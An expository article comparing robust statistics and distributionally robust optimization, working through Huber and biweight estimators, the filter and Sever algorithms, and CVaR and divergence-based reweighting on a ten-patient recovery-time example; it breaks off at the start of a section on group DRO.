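# Outlier suppression in robust statistics compared with worst-case reweighting in distributionally robust optimization

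## Corrupted training data and changed conditions of use

Robust statistics and distributionally robust optimization (DRO) are methods for fitting a model to data that may be misleading. Robust statistics took shape in the 1960s to deal with erroneous measurements, and its methods limit how far a few of them can move the result. DRO, which has roots in statistics, operations research and control theory, addresses the risk that the model will be used under different conditions from those that produced the data. It chooses the model with the smallest expected loss under the worst distribution in a set of plausible ones, called the ambiguity set. Robust statistics tends to lower the weight of a data point that fits badly, while DRO tends to raise it.

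### Average-loss training

Suppose a hospital has recorded that ten patients took 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 50 days to recover from an operation, and it wants one number to quote to the next patient. That number is the fitted parameter, θ. (In a large neural network, θ would stand for billions of numbers, but the logic is the same.) The ten recorded values are the sample, so n = 10. A loss function ℓ(θ, z) measures how bad it is to quote θ to a patient who turns out to need z days. The usual choice for a problem like this is the squared loss, (z − θ)².

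Average-loss training, which machine-learning papers call empirical risk minimization, picks the θ that minimizes

(1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z₁) + ℓ(θ, z₂) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)].

With squared loss, the minimizer is the mean, here 14 days. This is a poor estimate of a typical patient's recovery time, since nine of the ten people recovered within 8 to 12 days and the other took 50. At θ = 14, the nine ordinary values together contribute 156 to the total loss, while the 50 contributes 1,296, or about 89 percent.

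A high-loss point is a training example that the current model fits much worse than the rest. It may or may not be an outlier, which is a point that did not come from the distribution the analyst meant to sample.

The factor 1/n in the formula gives every point the same weight. An analyst can instead use any nonnegative weights that sum to one, and minimizing the squared loss then gives the weighted mean. If the 50 has weight w and the other nine values share the remainder equally, the estimate is θ = 10 + 40w, so any disagreement about how to treat the 50 is a disagreement about w. Equal weights (w = 0.1) give 14, ignoring the 50 (w = 0) gives 10, and giving it half the total weight (w = 0.5) gives 30.

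### From the clean distribution to the place of use

Equal weights make sense when the sample is a fair miniature of the cases the model will meet. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, set out the path along which that can fail:

P₀ → (contamination) → P_train → (sampling) → sample → (shift) → P_test

P₀ is the clean distribution, the one the data would have had without errors or tampering. Contamination turns it into P_train, the distribution that generates the training data. The analyst's sample consists of n random draws from P_train, and the model trained on it is then used on cases from P_test. Distribution shift is a difference between P_test and P₀, even though the last arrow in the diagram starts at the sample. If a model is trained on corrupted records and then applied to clean cases from the same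 source, there is contamination but no distribution shift.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) mentions two sources of contamination, natural outliers in biological data sets and data poisoning, in which an attacker adds fake examples to a training set. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) list hidden subpopulations, unknown changes in the mix of inputs, and unmodelled effects of time as causes of distribution shift. For example, the hospital might open a clinic in a town with much older patients.

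A larger sample reduces the error that comes from chance, but it does not correct for corrupted training data or changed conditions of use, because the additional draws still come from the wrong distribution.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts these errors by timing. Contamination happens before the analyst chooses θ, and shift happens afterwards. I think this is the clearest difference between the two fields.

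The analyst can look for contamination in the sample and perhaps undo its effects, but can only prepare for a shift that occurs after the data are collected, because the sample contains no trace of it. This is why Blanchet and colleagues describe robust statistics as the optimistic tradition and DRO as the pessimistic one.

### Three models of contamination

To prove anything about corrupted data, a statistician must first specify what the corruption can do. Statisticians usually model it as an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the data. The three most common versions differ in what the adversary can see and change.

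The oldest is the mixture that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964:

P_train = (1 − ε) · P₀ + ε · H.

Each training point comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from H, a distribution the adversary picks freely but without seeing the sample. This adversary can add bad points but cannot remove good ones. The number of bad points is random. With ε = 0.1 and ten draws, the expected number is one, but about 35 percent of samples contain none and about 26 percent contain two or more. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, thought that his colleagues paid too little attention to this, and pointed out that a contamination rate of 1 percent has "entirely different effects" in a sample of 10 and in a sample of 1,000.

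A more generous model allows any P_train within total variation distance ε of P₀. The total variation distance between two distributions is the smallest fraction of probability mass that has to move to turn one into the other. Every Huber mixture lies inside this ball, since it moves at most ε of the mass, but the ball also contains distributions that are not Huber mixtures. Suppose that one patient in ten really takes about 50 days to recover. A Huber mixture with ε = 0.1 keeps at least nine-tenths of every part of P₀, so slow recoveries still make up at least 9 percent of the training distribution. An adversary who can choose any distribution in the ball can delete all the slow recoveries and put their mass at 10 days. Diakonikolas and Kane accordingly rank this model as strictly stronger than Huber's. Deletion is also harder to notice, because it leaves no high-loss point behind.

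In the strongest of the three models, an adversary inspects n clean points drawn from P₀ and then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. In *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023), this adversary also knows the true distribution and the algorithm that will process the data. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that the model covers samples from any distribution close to P₀ in total variation, and therefore also the case where nobody tampered with the data but the analyst's assumed distribution is slightly wrong. So a guarantee against this adversary carries over to the weaker models, apart from chance variation in the number of bad points.

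Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compared adaptive adversaries, who see the sample before corrupting it, with oblivious adversaries, who must commit to their corruption beforehand. They proved that an analyst can make any algorithm that withstands oblivious adversaries withstand adaptive ones by collecting a larger sample and running the original algorithm on a random subset of it. This works because the adversary cannot foresee which points will be in the subset.

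Handling an adversary who sees the sample before deleting points can require much more data. In the general bound, the required sample grows with the fourth power of the original size, and some increase is unavoidable. For example, to estimate how many of m possible values a uniform distribution actually takes, roughly √m points suffice if the adversary deletes without seeing the sample, but on the order of m are needed if the adversary sees it first, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result also requires a finite set of possible values, or a finely rounded version of a continuous one. Whether the adversary sees the sample therefore matters a good deal for how much data one needs, and much less for which tasks are possible.

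In all three models, the budget limits how many points are bad but not how far off they are. With ε = 0.1, the inspecting adversary may change only one of the ten recovery times, but it can change that one to 50 or 50 million and so move the mean as far as it likes.

### How "robust" came to name both

George Box introduced the word "robust" into statistics in 1953. In *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, Box (1979) defined a robust procedure as one whose answers are insensitive to departures "of a kind which occur in practice" from ideal assumptions.

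Huber traces robust statistics to a dispute about how to measure the spread of errors. In 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended averaging the absolute deviations. Ronald Fisher correctly objected that the root-mean-square deviation is 12 percent more efficient when errors follow the normal distribution. John Tukey later mixed in a small fraction ε of errors with three times the standard deviation and found that Eddington's measure was more efficient for every ε between 0.002 and 0.5, so two or three bad observations in a thousand are enough to reverse Fisher's comparison. Huber estimates that 1 to 10 percent of observations in real data are typically contaminated.

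Huber's response was itself a worst-case calculation. He looked for the estimator whose largest variance over all mixtures with a given ε is smallest (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Robust statistics*). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) also credits him with coining the phrase "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) has a separate origin, in a problem that Herbert Scarf studied in 1958. A newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand must choose the order that does best under the least favourable demand distribution with that mean and variance. Huber used "distributionally robust" to describe protection against outliers, but a common DRO procedure gives outliers extra weight.

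The meaning of "robustness" also shifted within robust statistics during the 1970s. Under Tukey's influence, many statisticians began using the word to mean strong performance across a wide range of heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are fairly common. Huber kept the older meaning, which was stability under small departures from a specified model.

### Two readings of the 50

One possible explanation for the 50 is that a clerk meant to type 10. The clean distribution then centres on about 10 days, the sample contains one outlier, and the contaminated fraction is ε = 0.1. If the other nine values represent future patients fairly, quoting θ = 14 instead of θ = 10 raises the average squared loss from 1.33 to 17.33, a factor of thirteen. The 50 would then deserve less than its one-tenth weight, perhaps none, and robust statistics supplies estimators that suppress it.

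In the other story, the record is correct. The patient belongs to a real minority, a share α = 0.1 of all patients, whose condition takes around 50 days to recover from, so the 50 is not an outlier. An estimate of 10 days that discards it will be wrong by about 40 days for every such patient. If the hospital later takes over a district where half the patients have the condition, the mean recovery time there will be about 30 days, and 10 will be a worse estimate than 14.

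The second story does not by itself justify extra weight. If future patients resemble past ones and the hospital cares only about the average squared loss, 14 is the right number and the weights should be equal. Giving the minority more than a tenth of the weight makes sense only if the hospital fears that the minority's share will grow or decides that the people the model serves worst should count for more. In either case, DRO's worst-case weights are a way to decide how much weight to add.

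Both cases produce the same ten numbers. The 50 has a loss of 1,296 at θ = 14 in each, and ε in the first case equals α in the second. A fitting procedure that uses only the sample must therefore treat the two cases alike. The data alone provably cannot show which case applies, so they cannot settle whether the 50 should have a weight below or above one tenth.

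## How robust statistics finds and suppresses outliers

If a clerk mistyped the 50, the hospital needs an estimate that one bad record cannot inflate. Since the 1960s, statisticians have had good tools for this when each patient has only one measurement. With hundreds of measurements per patient, those tools either fail or take too long to compute. The first fast methods with strong guarantees for such data date from 2016.

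### Estimating a single number

The median is the middle value of the sorted data, or the average of the two middle values if the count is even. The fifth and sixth recovery times are both 10, so the median is 10 days. The median also minimizes the sum of the absolute deviations |z − θ|, which grow much more slowly with distance than squared deviations do.

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the data at each end and averages the rest. Dropping the 8 and the 50 leaves eight recovery times, which average 10.25 days. The analyst does not have to guess whether the errors are too high or too low, but trimming also removes the 8, which is a good value.

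Huber's estimator of 1964 keeps every point and limits its effect. Write r = z − θ for the residual, the gap between a recorded value and the estimate, and choose a threshold c. The loss is

ℓ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ c, and c · (|r| − c/2) if |r| > c.

The Huber loss is quadratic within a distance c of the estimate and linear beyond it. A very large c gives the mean, and a very small c gives the median. Huber calls such estimators "intermediaries between sample mean and sample median" in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1992, a reprint of the 1964 paper).

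The slope of the loss, ψ(r), is the pull that a point exerts on the estimate, and at the minimum all the pulls add up to zero. Under squared loss the pull is proportional to r, so it grows with distance. Under Huber's loss it stops growing at c. With c = 1.5 days, the 8 pulls down by 1.5, the 12 and the 50 each pull up by 1.5, and the seven values from 9 to 11 pull with their full residuals. Those seven values sum to 70, so the balance is

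−1.5 + (70 − 7θ) + 1.5 + 1.5 = 0,

and θ = 71.5/7, or about 10.21 days. The answer would be the same if the clerk had typed 50 million. It is also a weighted mean, with weights proportional to ψ(r)/r, in which the 50 has about 0.4 percent of the total weight instead of its original 10 percent.

For a redescending estimator, the pull returns to zero at large distances. The best-known example is Tukey's biweight. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* gives its pull as

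ψ(r) = r · (1 − (r/c)²)² if |r| ≤ c, and 0 otherwise.

With c = 4.685 days, the value of 50 has zero weight. The other nine values are symmetric around 10, so the estimate is exactly 10.

Rejecting outliers completely makes the estimate harder to compute. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) points out that redescending estimators always have a nonconvex loss, so an algorithm can get stuck in a local minimum that is not the lowest one. The ten recovery times produce such a minimum at θ = 50, where the value 50 fits perfectly and the other nine are too far away to affect the estimate. An analyst therefore has to start the search from a point that outliers barely affect, such as the median.

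Thresholds of a few days suit these data only because ordinary recovery times differ by a day or two. In general, the analyst divides the residuals by an estimate of their spread, which must also be robust. The root-mean-square deviation of the ten values is 12 days, almost entirely because of the 50-day value. With that measure of spread, Huber's usual threshold of 1.345 units would be 16 days, and the estimated recovery time would rise to 11.8 days. A common remedy is to use the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median. Here the MAD is 1 day, which statisticians multiply by 1.48 to match the standard deviation of normal data. The threshold is then 2 days and the estimated recovery time is 10.25 days.

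The constants 1.345 and 4.685 trade some efficiency for robustness. As Klooster and Nielsen (2025) explain in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, each gives its estimator 95 percent of the mean's efficiency on clean normal data, so an analyst whose data turn out to be clean has wasted only about a twentieth of the sample. The median needs about 57 percent more observations than the mean for the same precision on such data.

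### Influence function and breakdown point

The influence function describes what a very small amount of contamination at a point x does to an estimate. Let T(P) be the estimate that a procedure returns for a distribution P, and let Dₓ be the distribution with all its mass at x. Then

IF(x) = lim (as ε → 0) of [T((1 − ε) · P + ε · Dₓ) − T(P)] / ε.

*Highly Efficient Estimators with High Breakdown Point for Linear Models* (2022) credits this definition to Frank Hampel. For the mean, the influence function is x minus the mean, which has no upper limit. For Huber's estimator and the biweight, it is proportional to ψ, so it levels off for Huber's estimator and falls back to zero for the biweight. Adding the 50 to the other nine recovery times raises the mean by 4 days but Huber's estimate by only 0.21, while the median and the biweight stay at 10.

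The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that, if replaced with arbitrary values, can move an estimate arbitrarily far. A single value can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is zero in large samples. The trimmed mean above tolerates one bad value but not two. If the clerk also turns the 12 into a 50, the trimmed mean rises to 15, while the median stays at 10 and Huber's estimate at 10.21. The median's breakdown point is one half. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) cites a 1983 result by David Donoho and Huber that no estimator that shifts along with the data can have a higher breakdown point. If most of the values were bad, they could look like a clean sample centred somewhere else.

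According to *Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function* (2021), a bounded ψ gives a bounded influence function and a breakdown point of one half, while an unbounded ψ gives a breakdown point of zero. Klooster and Nielsen qualify this for redescending estimators, which generally break down somewhat earlier. By their formula, the biweight's breakdown point is about 47 percent when the clean data are normal and the analyst knows their spread. An analyst who underestimates the spread gets less protection, because good points then fall outside the threshold too.

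A high breakdown point guarantees only that the error stays finite. Klooster and Nielsen asked whether an estimate also approaches the right value as the sample grows and the share of outliers stays fixed. They placed all the outliers just above the largest good value and proved that the median and Huber's estimator then converge to the wrong value. For example, if 90% of the sample is standard normal and the other 10% lies above all of those values, the overall median is the 55.6th percentile of the good values, which is 0.14 standard deviations too high however large the sample gets.

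Under suitable conditions the biweight does converge to the right value, because distant points have no effect on it. Huber's estimate bounds the influence of these points instead of discarding them, so if the 50 belongs to a real patient, that patient still slightly affects Huber's estimate but not the biweight.

The convergence result assumes that even the nearest outlier moves further from the centre of the good data as the sample grows. Confidence intervals also require a consistent estimate of the spread, which the MAD does not provide under contamination. Klooster and Nielsen therefore point to least trimmed squares, which chooses a fixed-size subset of the data and a fit together to minimize the subset's sum of squared residuals. If the subset has nine of the ten recovery times, the method drops the 50 and returns 10. Blanchet and colleagues describe robust statistics in general as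 a double minimization of this kind, over the fit and over the distributions the data might have had before contamination.

### Why distance fails in high dimension

Suppose the hospital now records 100 measurements per patient, and clean records follow a standard normal distribution, with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. A clean record's squared distance from the mean is the sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so a typical clean record is about 10 units from the mean. Nearly all lie between 8 and 12 units away.

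An adversary who controls a fraction ε = 0.1 of the records can place them all at distance 10 from the mean in a single direction v. These records are no farther out than ordinary patients, yet they move the mean by 0.1 × 10 = 1. A distance rule strict enough to catch them would also discard about half of the good records. With d measurements per patient, the same attack moves the mean by ε√d, which grows with d.

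Taking the median of each measurement separately does not help. If v is the diagonal, every bad record has the value 1 on all 100 measurements, which is not unusual for any single measurement. Each median rises by about 0.14, which adds up to a distance of 1.4 over 100 measurements, more than the error of the mean. Diakonikolas and Kane report errors of order ε√d for this estimator and also for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Tukey proposed a median that controls the error in every direction at once, but it is NP-hard to compute. An exhaustive method with the same accuracy takes time that grows like 2ᵈ, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 measurements.

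The attack does leave a mark on the variance. Along v, the variance rises from 1 to

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9.9.

If a fraction ε of the points moves the mean by an amount m in some direction, those points must lie m/ε away on average, and they add roughly m²/ε to the variance in that direction. Bad points scattered in random directions add little variance in any one direction, but their errors also largely cancel, so the analyst can leave them in and look only for groups of points that shift the mean in the same direction.

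### Stability

A large variance is evidence of contamination only if clean data would not produce it. The usual way to make this precise is a condition called stability, which Diakonikolas and Kane define for clean distributions with mean μ and variance 1 in every direction. A finite set S of points is (ε, δ)-stable if, for every unit vector v and every subset S′ that contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of S,

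- the average of v · (x − μ) over S′ is at most δ in absolute value, and
- the average of (v · (x − μ))² over S′ differs from 1 by at most δ²/ε.

Stability means that deleting a fraction ε of the set cannot change its mean or variance very much in any direction. Removing the largest tenth of a big standard normal sample lowers its mean by about 0.2. Removing the tenth furthest from the mean lowers its variance from 1 to about 0.62, so the sample is roughly (0.1, 0.2)-stable. The recovery times are far from stable, since deleting the value 50 alone moves their mean by 4 days.

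Stability lets an analyst use the variance to bound the error of the mean. Suppose an adversary replaces a fraction ε of a stable set. If the corrupted set still has variance of at most 1 + λ in every direction, its mean is within a constant times δ + √(ελ) of the true mean. The analyst can check this condition without knowing which points are bad.

### The filter

The filter removes points until the data pass this check. Diakonikolas, Kane and four co-authors developed it in 2016 and 2017. One version for n points works as follows.

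1. Compute the mean m and the covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the unit vector v along which their variance is largest.
3. If that variance is close enough to what clean data would show, stop and return m.
4. Otherwise give each point the score (v · (x − m))², and set all scores except the εn largest to zero.
5. Remove each point with a probability proportional to its score, so that the point with the highest score always goes, and return to step 1.

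For example, a dataset might have 10,000 records of 100 measurements each, with 1,000 of the records bad in the way described above. The mean m lies 1 unit along v, so each bad record scores (10 − 1)² = 81. A good record scores about 2 on average, and practically none reaches 81. The bad records have the 1,000 largest scores, all equal, so the first round removes exactly those records.

A cleverer adversary would place the bad points among the extreme good ones, and the filter would then remove some of both. On average, it would still remove at least as many bad points as good ones, which is proved by comparing their scores. Suppose the variance along v is 1 + λ, with λ at least 8δ²/ε. Stability limits the good points' total score to about n, so most of the excess λn must come from the bad points. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the bad points' scores add up to at least (16/3) · nδ²/ε. There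 are at most εn bad points, so the εn largest scores in the whole set add up to at least as much.

Some of those εn points can be good, but their scores can't add up to much. If a few good points accounted for a large part of the good points' variance, deleting them would change that variance a lot, which stability rules out. The scores of the good points among the εn sum to little more than 2nδ²/ε, which is less than half of the total. Each point is removed with probability proportional to its score, so at least as many bad points as good ones are removed in expectation.

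An unlucky run can still remove too many good points. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with probability at least two-thirds, the filter never removes more than a fraction 6ε of the good points, assuming that the clean sample is stable under losses of that size. An analyst can avoid the randomness by lowering each point's weight in proportion to its score, but this may take up to εn rounds. On real data, the randomized version usually finishes in a few rounds.

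The weighted form of the method searches for weights of at most 1/((1 − ε)n) per point under which no direction has too much variance. For ten points and ε = 0.1, the maximum weight is 0.111, only slightly above the equal weight of 0.1. The filter can therefore reduce a point's weight to zero but can raise other points' weights only slightly.

### How accurate the estimate can be

The accuracy depends on what the analyst can assume about the clean data. The table gives the error of the estimated mean, as Diakonikolas and Kane report it. It omits constant factors and, for the sample size, some logarithmic factors. The results hold against an adversary who can inspect the sample and replace points.

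| Assumption about the clean data | Error of fast algorithms | Smallest possible error | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | σ√ε | d/ε |
| Variance 1 in every direction, bounded k-th moments | ε^(1 − 1/k) | ε^(1 − 1/k) | d/ε^(2 − 2/k) |
| Variance 1 in every direction, tails no heavier than normal | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² |
| Normal, variance 1 in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) | ε | d/ε² |

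The number of measurements d affects how much data the analyst needs, but not the error that remains. Stronger assumptions help most when contamination is low, because reducing ε from 10 percent to 1 percent divides √ε by about three and ε by ten.

The lower bounds on error come from pairs of clean distributions that an adversary can make indistinguishable. Suppose one distribution is always 0, and the other is 0 with probability 0.9 and 3.16 with probability 0.1. The second has mean 0.32 and variance 0.9, so both satisfy a variance bound of 1. An adversary who can alter a tenth of the data can make either one look like the other, so any estimate of the mean must be wrong by at least 0.16 in one of the two cases. When the adversary can alter a fraction ε of the data, the same construction gives an error of order √ε.

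The adversary can do less damage when the clean data are normal, because a normal distribution cannot have a tenth of its mass far from the centre. With ε = 0.1, an adversary who adds bad points can make two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0.28 apart produce identical data, so any estimator has an error of at least 0.14 for one of them. The median's error in the example above is exactly 0.14, so no estimator of a single number has a smaller worst-case error.

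These lower bounds are consistent with Klooster and Nielsen's finding that the biweight converges to the right value. Klooster and Nielsen assumed that the outliers end up far from the centre of the good data, whereas the adversary in the lower bounds hides bad points among the good ones.

For normal data, the error of fast algorithms is larger than the best possible error by a factor of √log(1/ε). This gap may be permanent, since Diakonikolas and Kane cite a proof that a broad class of algorithms, those that access the data only through estimated averages, cannot close it in polynomial time. If the adversary can add points but not delete any, a more elaborate filter reaches an error of order ε in polynomial time.

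### From points to gradients

Most machine-learning models predict something, such as whether an email is spam, and an outlier is then an example that distorts the predictions. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extended the filter to this setting by applying it to gradients. The gradient of a training example's loss shows how the example pulls on each component of θ. Once training on the average loss has converged, these pulls cancel out. Bad examples can shift that balance substantially only if their gradients are large and point in a common direction, which is the pattern the filter detects.

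Sever first trains the model as usual. It then computes each example's gradient at the fitted θ, subtracts the average gradient, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It removes the examples whose centered gradients have large squared projections onto that direction, retrains, and repeats these steps until the variance is acceptable. If the model only estimates a mean, the gradient is proportional to θ − z and the procedure reduces to the filter on points.

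The guarantee requires the gradients of the good examples to have variance at most σ² in every direction, for every θ. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns a θ at which the average gradient on clean data is of order σ√ε, plus the training algorithm's tolerance. If the loss is convex, this θ is close to optimal. For a neural network, whose loss is not convex, the result guarantees only that θ is nearly a stationary point, which could still be a poor model.

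Diakonikolas and colleagues compared Sever with rules that remove examples by their loss, the size of their gradient or the distance of their inputs from the mean. They also compared it with RANSAC, which fits many random subsets and keeps the best fit, and with training without any defence. They first tested the methods with ridge regression on a drug-discovery data set with 3,084 training examples and 410 features, using outliers designed to push the model towards predicting zero for everything. With 10 percent outliers, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on the uncorrupted data.

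The advantage over the best alternative is modest, but most of the alternatives did worse than no defence. As in the 100-dimensional attack, the outliers in this real data had losses and distances well inside the normal range, so these rules mostly removed good examples and raised the outliers' share of what was left.

In the second test, the researchers trained a spam classifier on 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus, using 5,116 features. They tried 96 settings of a data-poisoning attack. With 1 percent outliers, about 41 emails, Sever's worst error rate was 7.34 percent, compared with 13.43 to 20.48 percent for the alternatives. The error rate without outliers was 3 percent.

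With 3 percent outliers, Sever's worst error rate rose to 13.53 percent. The error stayed below about 7 percent in 42 of 48 attacks but was much higher in the other six. In those six, the corrupted model classified some of the outlier emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them. They became detectable only after Sever removed other outliers and retrained the model. A third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4 percent or less in all six attacks.

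These tests favoured all the filters in some respects. The researchers tuned the regularization on uncorrupted data and used the true ε to set the number of examples to remove, but an analyst would have neither. The tests also went beyond the theory by using far fewer examples than it assumes. The theorem for least-squares regression assumes a sample size of order d⁵/ε², and with 410 features d⁵ alone is about 10¹³.

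Diakonikolas and colleagues say Sever's main limitation is its variance assumption, because gradients in real data often vary a great deal in a few directions. A real subgroup with its own pattern could create such a direction, and Sever would then tend to remove its members. The experiments measured average test error, which would hardly change if Sever removed a small group of unusual but genuine examples.

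Later work has made robust mean estimation faster and easier to use. Li and colleagues list algorithms that run in nearly linear time and pass over the data only a logarithmic number of times. They also describe a deterministic version that needs ε but not the variance of the clean data. They use this kind of estimator inside a DRO algorithm.

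## How worst-case reweighting works and what it guarantees

If the 50 is a correct record, filtering it out discards the hospital's only information about patients who recover slowly. Worst-case reweighting keeps every record and gives more weight to those the model fits badly, up to a limit the analyst sets.

### Choosing a model against the worst weights

Worst-case reweighting is the form of DRO in which an imagined adversary may change the weights of the observed points but may not add new points or alter old ones. The analyst picks θ, and the adversary then picks weights q₁, …, qₙ from the ambiguity set. The analyst therefore solves

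min over θ of max over q of [q₁ · ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + qₙ · ℓ(θ, zₙ)].

Nobody is attacking the hospital here. The adversary stands for the different mixes of patients that the hospital might meet later. (An analyst who minimized over the weights as well would have the optimistic counterpart of DRO, which lowers the weight of high-loss points.)

Without a limit, the adversary would put all the weight on the worst-fitted point. The limit applies to the density ratio nqᵢ, the factor by which the adversary multiplies a point's original weight of 1/n. The analyst picks a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and allows all weights for which

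(1/n) · [f(nq₁) + … + f(nqₙ)] ≤ ρ.

The left side is an f-divergence, which measures how far the new weights are from equal weights, and ρ is the radius of the ambiguity set. Different choices of f give different weights.

The simplest limit is a cap on each point's weight, which *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) writes as qᵢ ≤ 1/(αn), so no point can have more than 1/α times its original weight of 1/n. The adversary does best by giving the maximum weight to points in order of loss, starting with the highest, until the weights add up to one. The worst-fitted fraction α of the points then have weight 1/(αn) each and the rest have none. (If αn is not a whole number, one point on the boundary takes the remainder.) The worst-case loss is therefore the mean loss over the worst-fitted fraction α, which statisticians call the conditional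 value at risk, or CVaR.

The chi-square divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, so large changes in weight use up the budget quickly. At the adversary's optimum, moving a little weight from one point to another must bring no gain. With a multiplier λ for the budget, this means that ℓᵢ − λ(nqᵢ − 1) is the same for every point that has any weight. Solving for the weight gives

qᵢ = max(ℓᵢ − η, 0) / (λn),

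where the threshold η makes the weights add up to one. Points with losses below η have no weight, and above η the weight grows linearly with the loss.

With the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of qᵢ · log(nqᵢ) must be at most ρ. By the same argument, ℓᵢ − γ · log(nqᵢ) is equal for all points, so qᵢ is proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/γ) and is never zero. A point whose loss is γ higher than another's has e ≈ 2.7 times its weight, and one whose loss is 5γ higher has about 148 times its weight.

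### The ten recovery times again

With α = 1, the cap is 1/n, so the weights must be equal and CVaR gives the mean, 14 days. With α = 0.5, the cap is 0.2 and the five worst-fitted values (50, 8, 9, 9 and one of the 10s) share the weight equally. Their mean is 17.2 days. With α = 0.2, only the 50 and the 8 have any weight, and the estimate is 29 days.

Lower values of α do not change the estimate. At θ = 29, the 50 and the 8 are both 21 days away. If θ rose any further, the 8 would become the worst-fitted point and pull the estimate back down, so the 50 never has more than half the weight.

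Moving the estimate from 14 to 29 days reduces the squared loss for the 50-day patient from 1,296 to 441, but raises the average squared loss for the other nine patients from 17 to 362. The hospital would then tell people who usually recover in ten days to expect a month.

### The dual form and its threshold

The min-max problem looks hard to solve, because the worst weights change whenever θ changes. For CVaR, an equivalent problem has no adversary in it. Any number η satisfies

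Σ qᵢℓᵢ = η + Σ qᵢ(ℓᵢ − η) ≤ η + (1/(αn)) · Σ max(ℓᵢ − η, 0),

since the weights sum to one and none exceeds 1/(αn). The right side is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case loss for every η. The smallest such bound equals the worst-case loss, and it occurs when η is the loss at the edge of the worst-fitted fraction α.

In the example with α = 0.5 and θ = 17.2, the threshold is the loss of the 10s, which is 51.84. Only the losses of the 50, the 8 and the two 9s exceed it. Their excesses add up to 1,087.6, and 51.84 + 0.2 × 1,087.6 = 269.36, which is also the mean of the five largest losses.

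The analyst can now minimize over θ and η together. If the loss is convex in θ, the combined problem is convex too. Points below the threshold have no effect on small changes in θ, so training concentrates on the points above it. For the chi-square ball, Duchi and Namkoong give the dual as the minimum over η of

√(1 + 2ρ) · √(average of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0)²) + η.

The square makes very large losses count for more than they do under CVaR.

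A popular shortcut for large data sets is to draw a small random batch, find the worst-case weights within it, and take a gradient step with those weights. This underestimates the worst-case loss on average, because a small batch often misses the worst points. For convex losses, Levy and colleagues bound this bias and show that the number of gradient evaluations need not grow with the size of the data set. For CVaR, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to 1/α. In their experiments on digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the bias was negligible even for batches of about ten examples, and their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than methods that use the whole data set at every step.

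### A guarantee for groups without labels

CVaR limits the loss of every sufficiently large group, even if the analyst has no idea which groups exist. The proof is short. Suppose a group makes up a share β of the training distribution P, with β ≥ α. Then

P = β · P_group + (1 − β) · P_rest.

For any set A of cases, P(A) ≥ β · P_group(A), so P_group(A) ≤ P(A)/β ≤ P(A)/α. The group's density ratio therefore never exceeds 1/α, so the group's own distribution is one the adversary can choose. The CVaR is the highest expected loss among the distributions the adversary can choose, so the group's expected loss cannot exceed it.

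At θ = 17.2, for example, no set of five or more of the ten patients has a mean squared loss above 269. The patient who took 50 days has a loss of 1,076, because α = 0.5 protects only groups that make up at least half the sample. With α = 0.1 and θ = 29, no patient has a loss above 441. The analyst doesn't need group labels, but does need a lower bound on the share of the smallest group worth protecting.

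The other two divergences give the same guarantee if the radius is large enough. A density ratio of at most 1/α implies a chi-square divergence of at most ½(1/α − 1) and a KL divergence of at most log(1/α). The table compares the three ambiguity sets for α = 0.5.

| Ambiguity set | Limit | Estimate in days | Weight of the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | density ratio ≤ 2 | 17.2 | 0.20 |
| Chi-square | ρ = 0.5 | 25.2 | 0.39 |
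| Kullback-Leibler | ρ = log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 28.6 | 0.48 |

All three protect every group that makes up at least half of the patients. The chi-square and KL balls also contain weightings that more than double the weight of a single point, so they are more conservative than this protection requires. In *DORO*, a paper on outlier-resistant DRO, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove that the worst group's loss is at most the CVaR, which is at most the chi-square worst case. They use the radius ½(1/α − 1)², which equals 0.5 for α = 0.5 but is much larger than necessary for small groups. For α = 0.1 it is 40.5, whereas 4.5 is enough.

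Even CVaR can be a loose bound. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, point out that it is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss. If a well-served group contains a few people with very high losses, they can fill the worst-fitted fraction α, and DRO then puts its weight on a group that was already doing well on average.

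### Adversaries with labels, and adversaries that move points

If the analyst knows which group each training example belongs to, the adversary can be much weaker. Group DRO minimizes the highest average loss among the groups. The adversary may weight the groups in any way, even putting all the weight on the smallest one, but must weight all examples within a group equally.

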